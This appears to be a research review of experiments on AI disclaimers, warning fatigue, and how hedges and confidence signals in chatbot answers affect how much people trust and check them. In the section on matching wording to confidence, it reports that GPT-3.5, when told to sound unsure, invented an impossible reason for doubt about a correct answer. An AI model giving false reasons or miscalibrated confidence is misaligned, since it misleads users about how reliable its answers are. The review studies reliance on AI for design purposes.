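A text about AI's weaknesses can also make AI seem more credible. *Always Check Important Information!* (2025), by Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle, reports three experiments in which people read information about automated writing and then an article supposedly written by an AI. Henestrosa's doctoral thesis, *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication* (2025), reprints the paper and gives the details.

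The first experiment took place in November 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. Its 341 German-speaking participants read a basic description of automated writing, sometimes with its strengths or limitations added, and then two articles on climate change. They rated the credibility of the neutrally worded article at 5.90 out of 7 after reading about strengths and 5.65 after reading about limitations, but the difference was not significant. Emotional wording, such as "catastrophic" and "terrifying", had a much larger effect than the added descriptions, lowering credibility by almost a full point.

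In the second experiment, with 409 Americans, a text about AI's limitations did lower the AI's credibility as a source, to 5.51 compared with 6.32 for a basic description. It did not significantly lower the article's credibility. The drop in source credibility occurred when the label named an AI as sole author, but there was no significant difference when the label said that a human had checked and revised the article.

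The third experiment, with 512 participants, included a group that read no introduction. A basic description made no difference compared with no introduction, but the text about strengths and the text about limitations both raised credibility ratings. If a warning makes readers trust a text more, it does harm when that text is wrong.

One explanation is that people take an admission of weakness as a sign of honesty. In *The Transparency Trap*, one respondent said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and so increased their confidence in the information. But one comment from a small exploratory survey of 52 mostly highly educated people doesn't show that this reaction is common. The survey's 378 ratings also reveal little about the effect of disclaimers, because participants reported almost as much influence from a disclaimer when there wasn't one. On a scale from 1 to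 5, they rated its influence at 3.12 on average for texts without a disclaimer and between 3.23 and 3.40 for texts with one.

Honesty cannot fully explain Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle's result either, because the text about strengths also raised credibility. Any detailed introduction may make a technology seem more familiar or the people presenting it seem more careful.

### Why the findings conflict

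Bo and colleagues' finding that a disclaimer improved reliance is statistically compatible with Kıyak and colleagues' finding of no effect in their medical trial. With the disclaimer, participants answering LSAT questions followed unhelpful advice less often (44% versus 56%, an odds ratio of 0.62) and helpful advice more often (71% versus 66%, an odds ratio of 1.26). Both odds ratios are well inside the medical trial's interval of 0.46 to 2.59, so a trial of that size could easily have missed effects like these.

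The LSAT participants also had more opportunity to benefit from a disclaimer. If it made them reread a question, they could discover that the advice was wrong, whereas a medical student who reread an ambiguous case would have found support for both diagnoses. Participants who saw no disclaimer followed more than half of the unhelpful LSAT advice, while ChatGPT persuaded the medical students to switch diagnoses less than a sixth of the time.

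Much of the disagreement about trust comes from studies measuring different things. The cards used by Zhou and colleagues and the passages used by Spearing and colleagues lowered trust in AI as a source of information. But neither the Spearing passages nor Henestrosa's text about limitations significantly reduced belief in a particular article. A reader can decide that AI is often unreliable and still find the article on the screen convincing, because a general warning does not identify anything wrong with that article.

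Only Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle's third experiment found an increase in credibility. Zhou and colleagues' cards may have worked differently because they contained examples of bad answers, which let readers experience being fooled in a way that a description of limitations does not. One participant wrote that some of the answers had seemed fine until they read about the problem on the card.

People can also react in opposite ways to the same disclaimer, which an average would not show. Spearing and colleagues cite an experiment by Kreps and colleagues in which a disclaimer made a news story less credible to Democrats only if the story suited their politics, and to Republicans only if it did not suit theirs. When a study finds no effect across its whole sample, some participants may therefore have become more sceptical while others ignored the warning or took it as reassurance.

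Many people in these experiments did not take in the disclaimer. In her first experiment, Henestrosa excluded 284 of 657 participants because they could not correctly say whether the introduction had emphasised strengths, limitations or neither. Excluding them should have made the introduction's effect look larger than it would be among ordinary readers, but the difference between emphasising strengths and emphasising limitations was still not significant. Participants also saw each disclaimer a few times at most, so the experiments do not show how one affects people who see it every day.

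In a June 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues class the three experiments by Bo, Kıyak and Spearing and their respective colleagues as studies of reliance alone. None recorded whether people checked anything, although ChatGPT's disclaimer includes the instruction "Check important info." A disclaimer could in principle make people check more without changing their average rate of agreement, if most of the answers they checked turned out to be right.

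Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in describing to users where a system tends to fail than in general warnings. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions helped people find errors and rely on AI more appropriately in three domains.

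## What repeated exposure does to warnings and confidence signals

Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day has its disclaimer footer on screen more than 3,000 times a year. In the disclaimer trial by Bo and colleagues, each participant answered only four questions. The closest evidence on longer exposure comes from warnings in computer security, weather forecasting and medicine.

### Habituation and learned discounting

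People who stop responding to warnings are often said to have "warning fatigue". *Reconceiving Domestic Burning Controls*, a study of air-quality alerts, attributes it to large numbers of "irrelevant or repeated alerts", but irrelevance and repetition are separate causes and need different remedies.

*Habituation* is a weakening response to a stimulus that recurs without consequence. A user who sees the same grey disclaimer every day stops looking at it, even if the answers above it are often wrong. In *learned discounting*, the user still notices and understands the warning but gives it little weight, because harm has seldom followed it. This can be sensible. If harm follows 3% of warnings and is only ten times as bad as the effort of checking, ignoring the warnings is better on average than checking every time.

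In both cases the person carries on as if there were no warning, so researchers can't tell from a low response rate which process is at work. They can test this by changing something that should affect only one of the two.

| What researchers change | If people have habituated | If people have learned to discount |
|---|---|---|
| The warning's appearance, but not how often harm follows | The response recovers | Little changes |
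| The time since the last warning | The response partly recovers after a break | Little changes, unless people forget their experience |
| How often harm follows, but not the number of warnings | Little changes | The response rises or falls with the rate of harm |

These predictions are idealised. For example, people who had discounted the old warning might take a redesigned one as a sign of a new danger and heed it for a while.

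For a warning to change behaviour, people must notice it, understand it, believe it and act on it. *Effectiveness of wireless emergency alerts for social distancing against COVID-19 in Korea* describes a similar sequence and adds that people also judge whether the risk applies to them. Losses compound across these stages. Suppose 40% of users notice a footer, 90% of those understand it, 60% of those believe it could apply to the answer in front of them, and half of those check the answer. Then 11% of all users check. If everyone noticed the footer, 27% would check, and any further gain would have to come from the later stages. Habituation mainly reduces the share who notice, while learned discounting reduces the shares who believe and act.

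### Security warnings over days and weeks

People can begin to habituate to warnings almost immediately. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning, and dropped further after that. Warnings that changed their appearance were more resistant to habituation.

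Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) studied repeated exposure over a longer period in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. On five consecutive days, 15 people lay in a brain scanner and rated the severity of warnings, each shown for three seconds, while a camera tracked their eyes. Twenty of the warnings looked the same all four times they appeared each day. Another twenty varied, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom.

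Activity in visual areas fell with repetition. The average number of fixations (points where the eyes came to rest) fell from 9.1 per viewing on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered by about 0.4 fixations overnight, not enough to offset the decline. The team estimated that varying the appearance slowed the loss of fixations by about a third within a day and about a fifth across the week.

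Someone who fixates less on a warning may still recognise it at a glance and respond correctly, so the team ran a second experiment to measure behaviour. For three weeks, 102 students used their own Android phones to download and rank three apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a notice listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had passed a quiz on this list. They saw an average of 4.7 notices a day, and more than a third of the notices included a forbidden permission.

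The share of risky apps that students rejected fell from 87% to 55% when the notice always looked the same, and from 87% to 76% when its appearance changed. Each additional notice reduced the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7% in the group that saw the unchanging notice and 1.2% in the group that saw the changing one. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds, although that estimate was significant only on a one-sided test.

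No student was harmed by installing a risky app, so the students could also have learned that the warnings were empty. Vance and colleagues accept that this "crying wolf" explanation is possible. But both groups had the same harmless experience, and the group with changing notices kept heeding them much more often. Both groups started at 87%, so the changing notices were not simply more alarming. Habituation is therefore a good explanation for most of the final 21-point gap between the groups. The fall from 87% to 76% in the group with changing notices could be due to discounting, slower habituation or boredom with the task.

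Habituation can also spread to warnings people have never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) asked 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. Some saw a simulated Firefox security warning after the first picture. Others had to dismiss 14 notices about their score before seeing the warning after the fifteenth.

One warning, a request to share the user's location, looked much like the score notices. About 25% of people accepted it when it came first, and about 46% accepted it after the 14 notices (odds ratio 2.60). Acceptance of a slightly less similar warning, about installing a browser extension, rose from about 25% to 39%, which was significant only on a one-sided test. Acceptance did not rise for two messages that looked quite different. Only about 3% of people accepted one of these, about saving a program, so the experiment could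 easily have missed a rise for that message.

To test for general tiredness, the team showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. These participants responded to it no faster after 14 notices than at the start, so tiredness does not explain the result. But people may have learned where to click. Vance and colleagues distinguish habituation from habit, which is an automatic action people learn because it gets them what they want. Someone who has clicked "continue" 14 times may click it again out of habit even if they have noticed the new message.

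Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025), in a later paper also called *The Fog of Warnings*, report two field experiments and a brain-imaging study on how habituation to routine notices spreads to warnings. They argue that this can happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart, and found that it happened less when warnings looked different from notices or required a different way of responding.

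### False alarms

Experiments that vary how often a warning is right provide better evidence of learned discounting. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), people repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), the 354 participants showed a significant cry-wolf effect of moderate size. They were also more likely to trust and follow warnings that included a probability. That fits learned discounting, because a probability lets people take some warnings more seriously than others.

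*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers of many safety systems set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible. As a result, most alarms are false, and operators may respond more slowly or less often. A standing caveat is the extreme case, equivalent to an alarm with a threshold of zero, because it appears on every answer.

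Discounting does not always follow the false-alarm rate closely, though. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some driving-simulator studies in which more false alarms reduced compliance and others in which compliance was similar at different false-alarm rates. In the paper's second experiment, participants ignored both high- and low-reliability warnings. The paper also cites a study in which false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system suffered less when it missed a hazard. By the same reasoning, an error without a hedge may catch users off guard if they depend on a chatbot's hedges.

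### Alerts in clinical software

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions, but doctors usually override the alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study and the type of alert.

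Prescribers often override even alerts with the highest severity rating. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 "very severe" interaction alerts at a large teaching hospital from 2019 to 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. About half of the alerts were for a single combination of two types of anticoagulant.

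Whether the doctors' behaviour is reasonable depends on the stakes as well as the low rate of recommendations. If 3.2% of alerts point to a real problem, attending to each one is worthwhile whenever missing a problem is more than about 31 times as bad as having to attend to an alert. A dangerous drug interaction can easily be that bad. Ignoring alerts in general can therefore be a mistake even if almost every individual override is correct.

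*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that doctors and other providers in primary care practices accepted only 40% of 24,849 drug interaction alerts, even though the practices had already screened out many unimportant ones. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 providers with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. Many of the others exposed patients to risks such as serotonin syndrome (a dangerous drug reaction), heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

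Override rates such as these don't show why doctors override alerts, though people often cite them as proof of alert fatigue. If most alerts are irrelevant, even a doctor who dismisses them all unread will be right to override most of them. To separate habituation from discounting, researchers would have to test whether doctors had read the alerts, or remove the irrelevant ones and see whether doctors then heeded the rest.

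### When repetition teaches

Repetition can also make a signal more useful. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people learn to correct for an AI whose stated confidence is misleading. In each of 50 rounds, 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots. They then saw the AI's choice of the colour with the most dots and its stated confidence, judged whether the choice was right, and immediately learned the answer. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue.

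The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence followed one of four patterns. The table gives the median confidence for each pattern and the share of participants' judgements that were correct in the first and last ten rounds.

| Pattern | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
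| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence about as well as they learned the standard pattern. They initially accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers, but only 19% by the end. They still accepted 92% of its right answers, so they had not become warier of all its answers.

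Li and Steyvers describe this learning with an equation for a user's belief *v* that an answer is right when the AI states confidence *c*:

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

Here *b* is the user's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly the user responds to differences in its confidence. After each round, the model adjusts both in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. With the overconfident AI, participants became more sceptical in general (average *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9) but more responsive to the AI's confidence (*w* rose from roughly 0.5 to nearly 3). The perceived chance that an answer was right fell from about 70% to about 32% when the AI stated 60% confidence, and rose from about 86% to almost 99% when it stated 90% confidence.

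The reversed pattern was much harder to learn, though it was just as informative. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of participants in that group still judged no more than 60% of answers correctly, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. These participants ended with an average *w* of 0.01, so they had mostly stopped using the confidence figure rather than learning to reverse it. If a model hedges its right answers more often than its wrong ones, many users may learn to ignore its hedges.

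A standing caveat is the same on every answer, so users can't learn from it which answers are more likely to be right. With enough feedback, they would learn roughly how often the answers are right with or without the caveat, and would then lose nothing by ignoring it.

The experiment made learning unusually easy, however. An ideal observer could have told whether an answer was right 97% of the time from the confidence figures alone. That corresponds to an AUROC above 0.99, compared with 0.56 for the unprompted hedges that Sadi and colleagues measured. Participants also saw about 25 errors in roughly nine minutes. Someone using a chatbot that is right 90% of the time would need about 250 answers to see that many errors, and would have to recognise each one. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or absent. Verbal hedges can also change meaning from one subject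 to another, as GPT-5's did.

### How much carries over to a chatbot footer

The claim that users tire of AI disclaimers is inferred from these other warnings. The inference is strongest for habituation, which requires only repetition, because a footer is constantly repeated. But a security warning or clinical alert interrupts people and requires a click, while a footer does neither. Some users may never notice the footer, so they have little attention to lose. The fall from 87% to 55% in the app experiment therefore suggests that footers also lose effect with repetition, but not by how much. Override rates do not apply to footers, because nobody has to dismiss one.

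A direct test might not take months. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, concluded from a five-day study that single-session experiments are a valid guide to longer-term habituation. Researchers could show the same disclaimer with 50 answers in an hour, change its appearance for half of the participants, and record how often each group checks the answers.

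Learned discounting would be harder to study in an hour, because it depends on the errors that users discover in ordinary use. Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong and the user discovers two of the errors. The footer was relevant to all ten wrong answers, but it seemed relevant to only two and felt like a false alarm on the other eight, so the user will discount it more than they should.

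Changing a footer's appearance might bring back some attention, but the user would still not know which answers to check. In the app experiment, each notice listed the permissions that made an app risky, so a student who read it knew what to do. Varying a warning's design is probably more useful when the warning already contains specific information.

Habituation to a footer could also weaken more informative cautions. The experiments on similar-looking warnings suggest that users may overlook a low-confidence label the first time it appears if it is in the same small grey type as the permanent notice. A distinct colour or position should reduce that risk. A hedge within a sentence is harder to overlook because users come across it while reading the answer. But if a chatbot opens every reply with the same caveat, users may learn to skip the opening, including any real hedge in it.

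## Experiments on uncertainty stated in the answer

Two people can read the same hedge and draw opposite conclusions about whether to check.

### How readers translate hedges into probabilities

Suppose a chatbot writes that the last train "probably" leaves at 23:40. One reader takes this to mean an 85% chance that the time is right, and another takes it to mean 60%. If missing the train would be four times as bad as having to look up the timetable, checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 25%, so only the reader who thinks 60% should check.

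Psychologists have studied differences in how people interpret words like "likely" for over half a century. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), they found early on that people attach widely varying numbers to the same word, and that these interpretations are stable across populations and contexts. People agree enough on five expressions ("very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely") for standard scales in medicine and intelligence work to be based on them. A developer who wants hedges to express degrees of doubt would do well to use a short list like this one.

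The same paper cites a finding by Belem and colleagues that language models translate such words into numbers much as people do, except that a model's own estimate of whether the statement is true distorts the result. This is a problem for researchers who use one model to score how certain another model's answer sounds, because the score may depend partly on the scoring model's estimate of whether the claim is true.

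Percentages avoid the translation, but readers may not like them. Warren and colleagues asked people how much they trusted a chatbot's replies before revealing which were right. They trusted replies with a confidence label most and those with a confidence percentage least, although the difference was only 0.13 standard deviations. No two indicators differed significantly in how accurate they made replies seem. Participants rated right replies only 0.16 standard deviations more accurate than wrong ones.

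### First-person and impersonal hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on hedges in AI answers, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They gave 404 American crowd workers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. One group had no AI help. The other three saw answers presented as coming from a fictional search engine, "AI system A". The team had taken these answers almost unchanged from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were right.

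For two of these groups, the team replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" in half of the answers with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The team chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right.

| | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
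|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Desire to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, neither of them significant. In a later paper, *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley describe the experiment as showing that hedging did not improve accuracy, which is wrong for the first-person hedges.

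When Kim and colleagues compared the two hedged groups directly, the only significant difference was that people who saw first-person hedges had less desire to use the system, so we can't conclude that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. Impersonal hedges had the clearer effect on the answers that contained them. In that group, agreement was 84.7% for unhedged answers and 70.9% for hedged ones, a significant difference. In the first-person group, agreement was 79.5% and 73.4%, and the difference was not significant.

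First-person hedges may have made people doubt the whole system, including the answers it gave without a hedge. In line with this, 20.7% of participants in the first-person group attributed the hedges to limitations of the AI, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. People who saw impersonal hedges more often attributed them to a hard question or conflicting sources.

Random hedges can't help anyone identify the wrong answers, so they must have improved accuracy by lowering reliance on the AI in general, as a standing caveat might. The AI was right only half the time, while people without it got 74.2% of the questions right, mostly by searching the internet, so relying on it less was likely to help. When an answer had a first-person hedge, participants reported using it less often (57.4% of the time, compared with 73.2% for unhedged answers) and searching the internet more often (34.1%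 compared with 23.0%). Participants who saw these hedges still did no better than those with no AI.

The same hedges could make people's final answers less accurate if the AI were right more often. In an exploratory analysis, a first-person hedge raised the share of correct final answers from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. At those rates, random hedging improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 26% of the time. Impersonal hedges raised the share from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when it was right, so their break-even error rate is about 43%. These estimates are imprecise, but many chatbots make fewer errors than that on everyday questions.

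### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues studied what might happen if an answer's wording matched the model's confidence. They prompted GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to include "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" in their answers, whatever the model's actual confidence, and to add a long explanation, a short one or none. Then 179 people estimated the chance that each answer was right. For all three models, their estimates were lowest for "not sure", higher for "somewhat sure" and highest for "sure". People can therefore rank such phrases correctly, even if they would attach different probabilities to them.

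The prompts affected the reasoning as well as the wording. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. With no instruction about confidence, GPT-3.5 correctly answered velocity and explained it properly. When told to sound unsure, it gave the same answer but added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A system prompt that asks for caution can evidently lead a model to give a false reason for doubt.

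To test matched wording, the team reanalysed existing trials. They set two cut-offs for the model's confidence and kept only the trials in which the phrase happened to fit: "not sure" below the lower cut-off, "somewhat sure" between the two and "sure" above the upper one. In these trials, participants' estimates were better calibrated than with the models' ordinary explanations, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

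This simulation may understate the benefit. Participants had also seen many phrases that did not match the model's confidence, so they had little reason to pay attention to any of them. People who used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence could learn to rely on that wording, as participants in Li and Steyvers's dot experiment learned to use the confidence figures.

However, matched wording did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Participants became better at judging which answers to doubt, but most did not know enough to find a better one. In the medical experiment, participants could search the internet, and their accuracy rose even though the hedges were random. Hedges may therefore help more when a chatbot provides a search engine or reliable links than when users can only guess again.

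### Length, explanations and tone

Other features of an answer, such as its length, can offset a hedge. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Even short explanations, with median lengths of 24 to 34 words, made them more confident than a bare nine-word statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

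*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Clickable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones, though by less than explanations did. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. A source or a contradiction gives the reader something specific to examine, which a hedge does not.

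A friendly tone can make errors more persuasive. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had a chatbot rewrite neutral answers in a warm style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!", without changing the facts. When the answer was wrong, participants' odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high with the warm version. Few participants mentioned the tone when explaining how they decided what to trust.

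Rewriting can also remove hedges altogether. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) reports that hedged scientific text became more assertive over a long chain of AI rewrites. Readers' average credibility rating for the originally hedged text rose from 3.78 to 4.42. Ratings for text that was assertive from the start rose even more, from 3.42 to 4.31, so the loss of hedges can't fully explain the increase.

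### Hedges on the right and wrong moves

Poelitz and colleagues directly compared accurately and inaccurately placed hedges. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person, the Helper, sees a target pattern and describes its pieces one at a time. An AI, the Worker, picks each piece from a set of 24, many of which look alike. In these recordings, the Worker ran on GPT-4.1, and the Helper could not see which piece it had picked.

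For the experiment, 210 British adults took the Helper's position. After each message from the Worker, they rated how likely it was that the Worker had picked the right piece and how confident it sounded. They then chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Their choices did not change the recording, so the experiment measured what people intended to do.

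Each participant saw one of five versions of the same moves.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | How confident the Worker sounded (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 85.5 |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 85.7 |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 58.5 |
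| Description, with hedges where the model was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% | 56.6 |
| Original message and a view of the Worker's board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 83.3 |

The Worker's original messages often just repeated the Helper's description, and participants accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A precise description of the piece the Worker placed cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points and left acceptance of right ones almost unchanged. For example, a Helper who asked for a spiral can see the mistake if the message says the Worker placed a piece with parallel lines. Developers could add such descriptions to a real product because writing them does not require knowing which moves are wrong.

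The hedges in the third row came from an *oracle*, someone who knows the right answer. The experimenters checked each move against the piece the Helper had meant and hedged only the wrong moves. Acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36.4%, not significantly different from the rate among participants who could see the board. No deployed system could place hedges this way, because a system that knew which moves were wrong could correct them.

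For the fourth row, the experimenters used the same wording but placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty. In a separate request, GPT-4.1 assigned a probability to each of the 24 pieces. The experimenters added a hedge whenever the entropy of those probabilities was above 1.34, slightly below the entropy of an even split between four pieces. They chose this threshold to make hedges about as common as errors in the original recordings.

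The experimenters, not the Worker, inserted the hedges in both conditions, so both tested targeted hedges from a wrapper. They based the hedges on the facts in one condition and on the model's confidence in the other.

Of the 42 moves that the uncertainty rule selected, 29 were wrong, a precision of 69%. Hedging moves at random would have given a precision of about 64%, because the Worker was wrong on about 64% of all the moves in the study. The odds of an error were only about 1.3 times as high for hedged moves as for all moves. If the Worker had been wrong on just 10% of moves and this ratio had stayed the same, only about 12% of the hedges would have fallen on errors.

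The rule missed many errors because the model could be confidently wrong. The model's entropy rose when the Helper's instructions were vague. But when the team added look-alike pieces to the board, accuracy fell by 12 to 25 percentage points at each step while entropy barely changed. GPT-4.1 often shifted most of its probability to one look-alike instead of dividing it among them. Hedges based on entropy would therefore flag vague instructions better than confusion between similar pieces.

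The misplaced hedges appear to have led participants to reject more of the right moves. On the 13 right moves that the rule selected, acceptance was 87% with the description alone and 49% with the hedge. On the 29 wrong moves, it was 57% and 41%. Participants could not tell which hedges to ignore, so they became warier of both right and wrong moves.

Each group had only about 42 people, so several of these differences are uncertain. Compared with the description alone, oracle hedges reduced acceptance of wrong moves overall by 20.7 percentage points, which was barely significant (p = .049). The evidence is stronger for the wrong moves that carried a hedge, where acceptance fell from 59% to 34% (p = .014). Oracle hedges did not significantly improve participants' ratings of which moves were right.

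Acceptance did not differ significantly between uncertainty-based hedges and the description alone. With the hedges, acceptance of wrong moves fell by 6.9 percentage points and acceptance of right moves by 18.4 (p = .09), and the gap between the two rates narrowed by 11.5 points (p = .14). The team did not test the fall from 87% to 49% separately. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges "can do more harm than good", which is plausible, but their data do not establish it. The data do show that uncertainty-based hedges were worse than oracle hedges. The gap between the acceptance rates was 27.3 points smaller with uncertainty-based hedges.

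On the puzzle moves in the study, GPT-4.1's reported confidence had an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance and well below what Yona and colleagues found for factual questions. Hedges based on a better signal would probably fall somewhere between the two conditions, but the experiment can't show where.

When the right answer depends on what the user meant, a model could respond with a clarifying question instead of hedging. In the same game, with images of the pieces, GPT-4.1 produced clarifying questions on only 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5's rate was about twice as high on turns where the original Worker had made a mistake (22.3%) as on turns where the Worker had not (11.1%). A question such as "Do you mean the clockwise spiral?" lets the Helper correct the mistake directly, whereas after "I'm not sure" the Helper must first work out what is wrong.

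Participants rated the interaction as less smooth in the versions that helped them, at 3.29 out of 5 with the oracle hedges and 3.00 when they could see the board, compared with 4.08 with the original messages. A company that tuned its chatbot to users' satisfaction ratings might therefore choose the original messages, with which users could not detect errors at all.

### Whether unhedged errors become more believable

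If some answers are hedged, users may take the lack of a hedge as a sign that an answer is correct. Researchers who study warnings on false news headlines call this the *implied truth effect*, because warnings on some headlines can make the others seem true, even if nobody has checked them.

Some of this extra trust is justified when hedges are well placed. In the earlier invented example, 70% of all answers were right, but 90% of the unhedged ones were, so a user should believe an unhedged answer more than they would if the model never hedged. But they will also be more likely to believe the six unhedged errors. The fewer of its errors the model hedges, the less the extra trust is justified.

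The two experiments allow a rough check. The table compares how often people accepted unhedged wrong answers when no answers were hedged and when some other answers were.

| Hedges on other answers | Acceptance when no answer had a hedge | Acceptance when some other answers did |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle, placed by the oracle | 51% | 37% |
| Puzzle, placed by model uncertainty | 56% | 62% |
| Medical questions, first-person, random | 67% | 56% |
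| Medical questions, impersonal, random | 67% | 67% |

Only the uncertainty-based hedges in the puzzle are consistent with an implied truth effect. With these hedges, acceptance of unhedged errors rose from 56% to 62%, and participants' average rating of how likely those errors were to be right rose from 61.1 to 67.3 out of 100. But Poelitz and colleagues did not test whether the rise in acceptance could be due to chance, and with groups of this size it easily could be.

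The evidence for the opposite effect is no stronger, since the oracle comparison is also descriptive and the medical figures come from separate statistical models of exploratory data. Still, hedges could plausibly spread doubt to other answers. Oracle hedges drew attention to real errors, which may have taught participants that the Worker often made them. First-person hedges seem to have lowered people's opinion of the whole system. A hedge may therefore make the answers around it more believable if users take it as a judgment of one answer, but less believable if they take it as information about the AI.

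### Showing uncertainty in more detail

Long answers often contain both solid and doubtful claims, and a single hedge cannot show which are which. Villavicencio and colleagues tested more detailed displays with 192 American graduates, who answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which got four of them right. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a bar with one score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that divided the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw individual words shaded in red, with darker shading for words to which the model had given a lower probability.

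| Display | Agreed with the AI | Correct answers | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Score for each argument | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shading for each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, whereas highlighting words in the experiment by Bo and colleagues made people follow wrong advice less often. One possible reason is an implied truth effect within the answer, where the rest of the text may look correct if only a few words are dark red. But the model can assign a high probability to every word of a false statement.

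The diagram reduced checking. People who saw it clicked a link in the AI's answer on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for those with no display, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They checked less even though they had the lowest confidence in their own answers. One said they had not checked because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without going elsewhere, but if so, their judgements were no more accurate.

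These results can't show how much detail is best, because the displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty. The bar, the diagram and the shading might have had different effects even at the same level of detail. The scores also came from methods that are often overconfident, which the team deliberately did not choose for quality, so detailed displays of a more reliable signal might do better.

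### Who checks an answer

People often misreport how much they check. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for about two-thirds of the answers, but they clicked a link for only about a third. Some may have counted reading the titles as reading the sources. Yazan and colleagues avoided this problem by asking participants to install a browser extension that recorded the pages they opened.

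Their 199 participants answered six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen and a button for searching the web. Three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong, and none expressed uncertainty. Eighty-two participants opened a page from a non-AI source on every question, and 63 never did. The other 54, about a quarter, checked only some of the answers.

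People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open a non-AI page, but the team measured trust after the task, so the chatbot's mistakes may have affected their trust. Without a cue, whether the answer was right made no detectable difference to whether participants checked it (p = .92).

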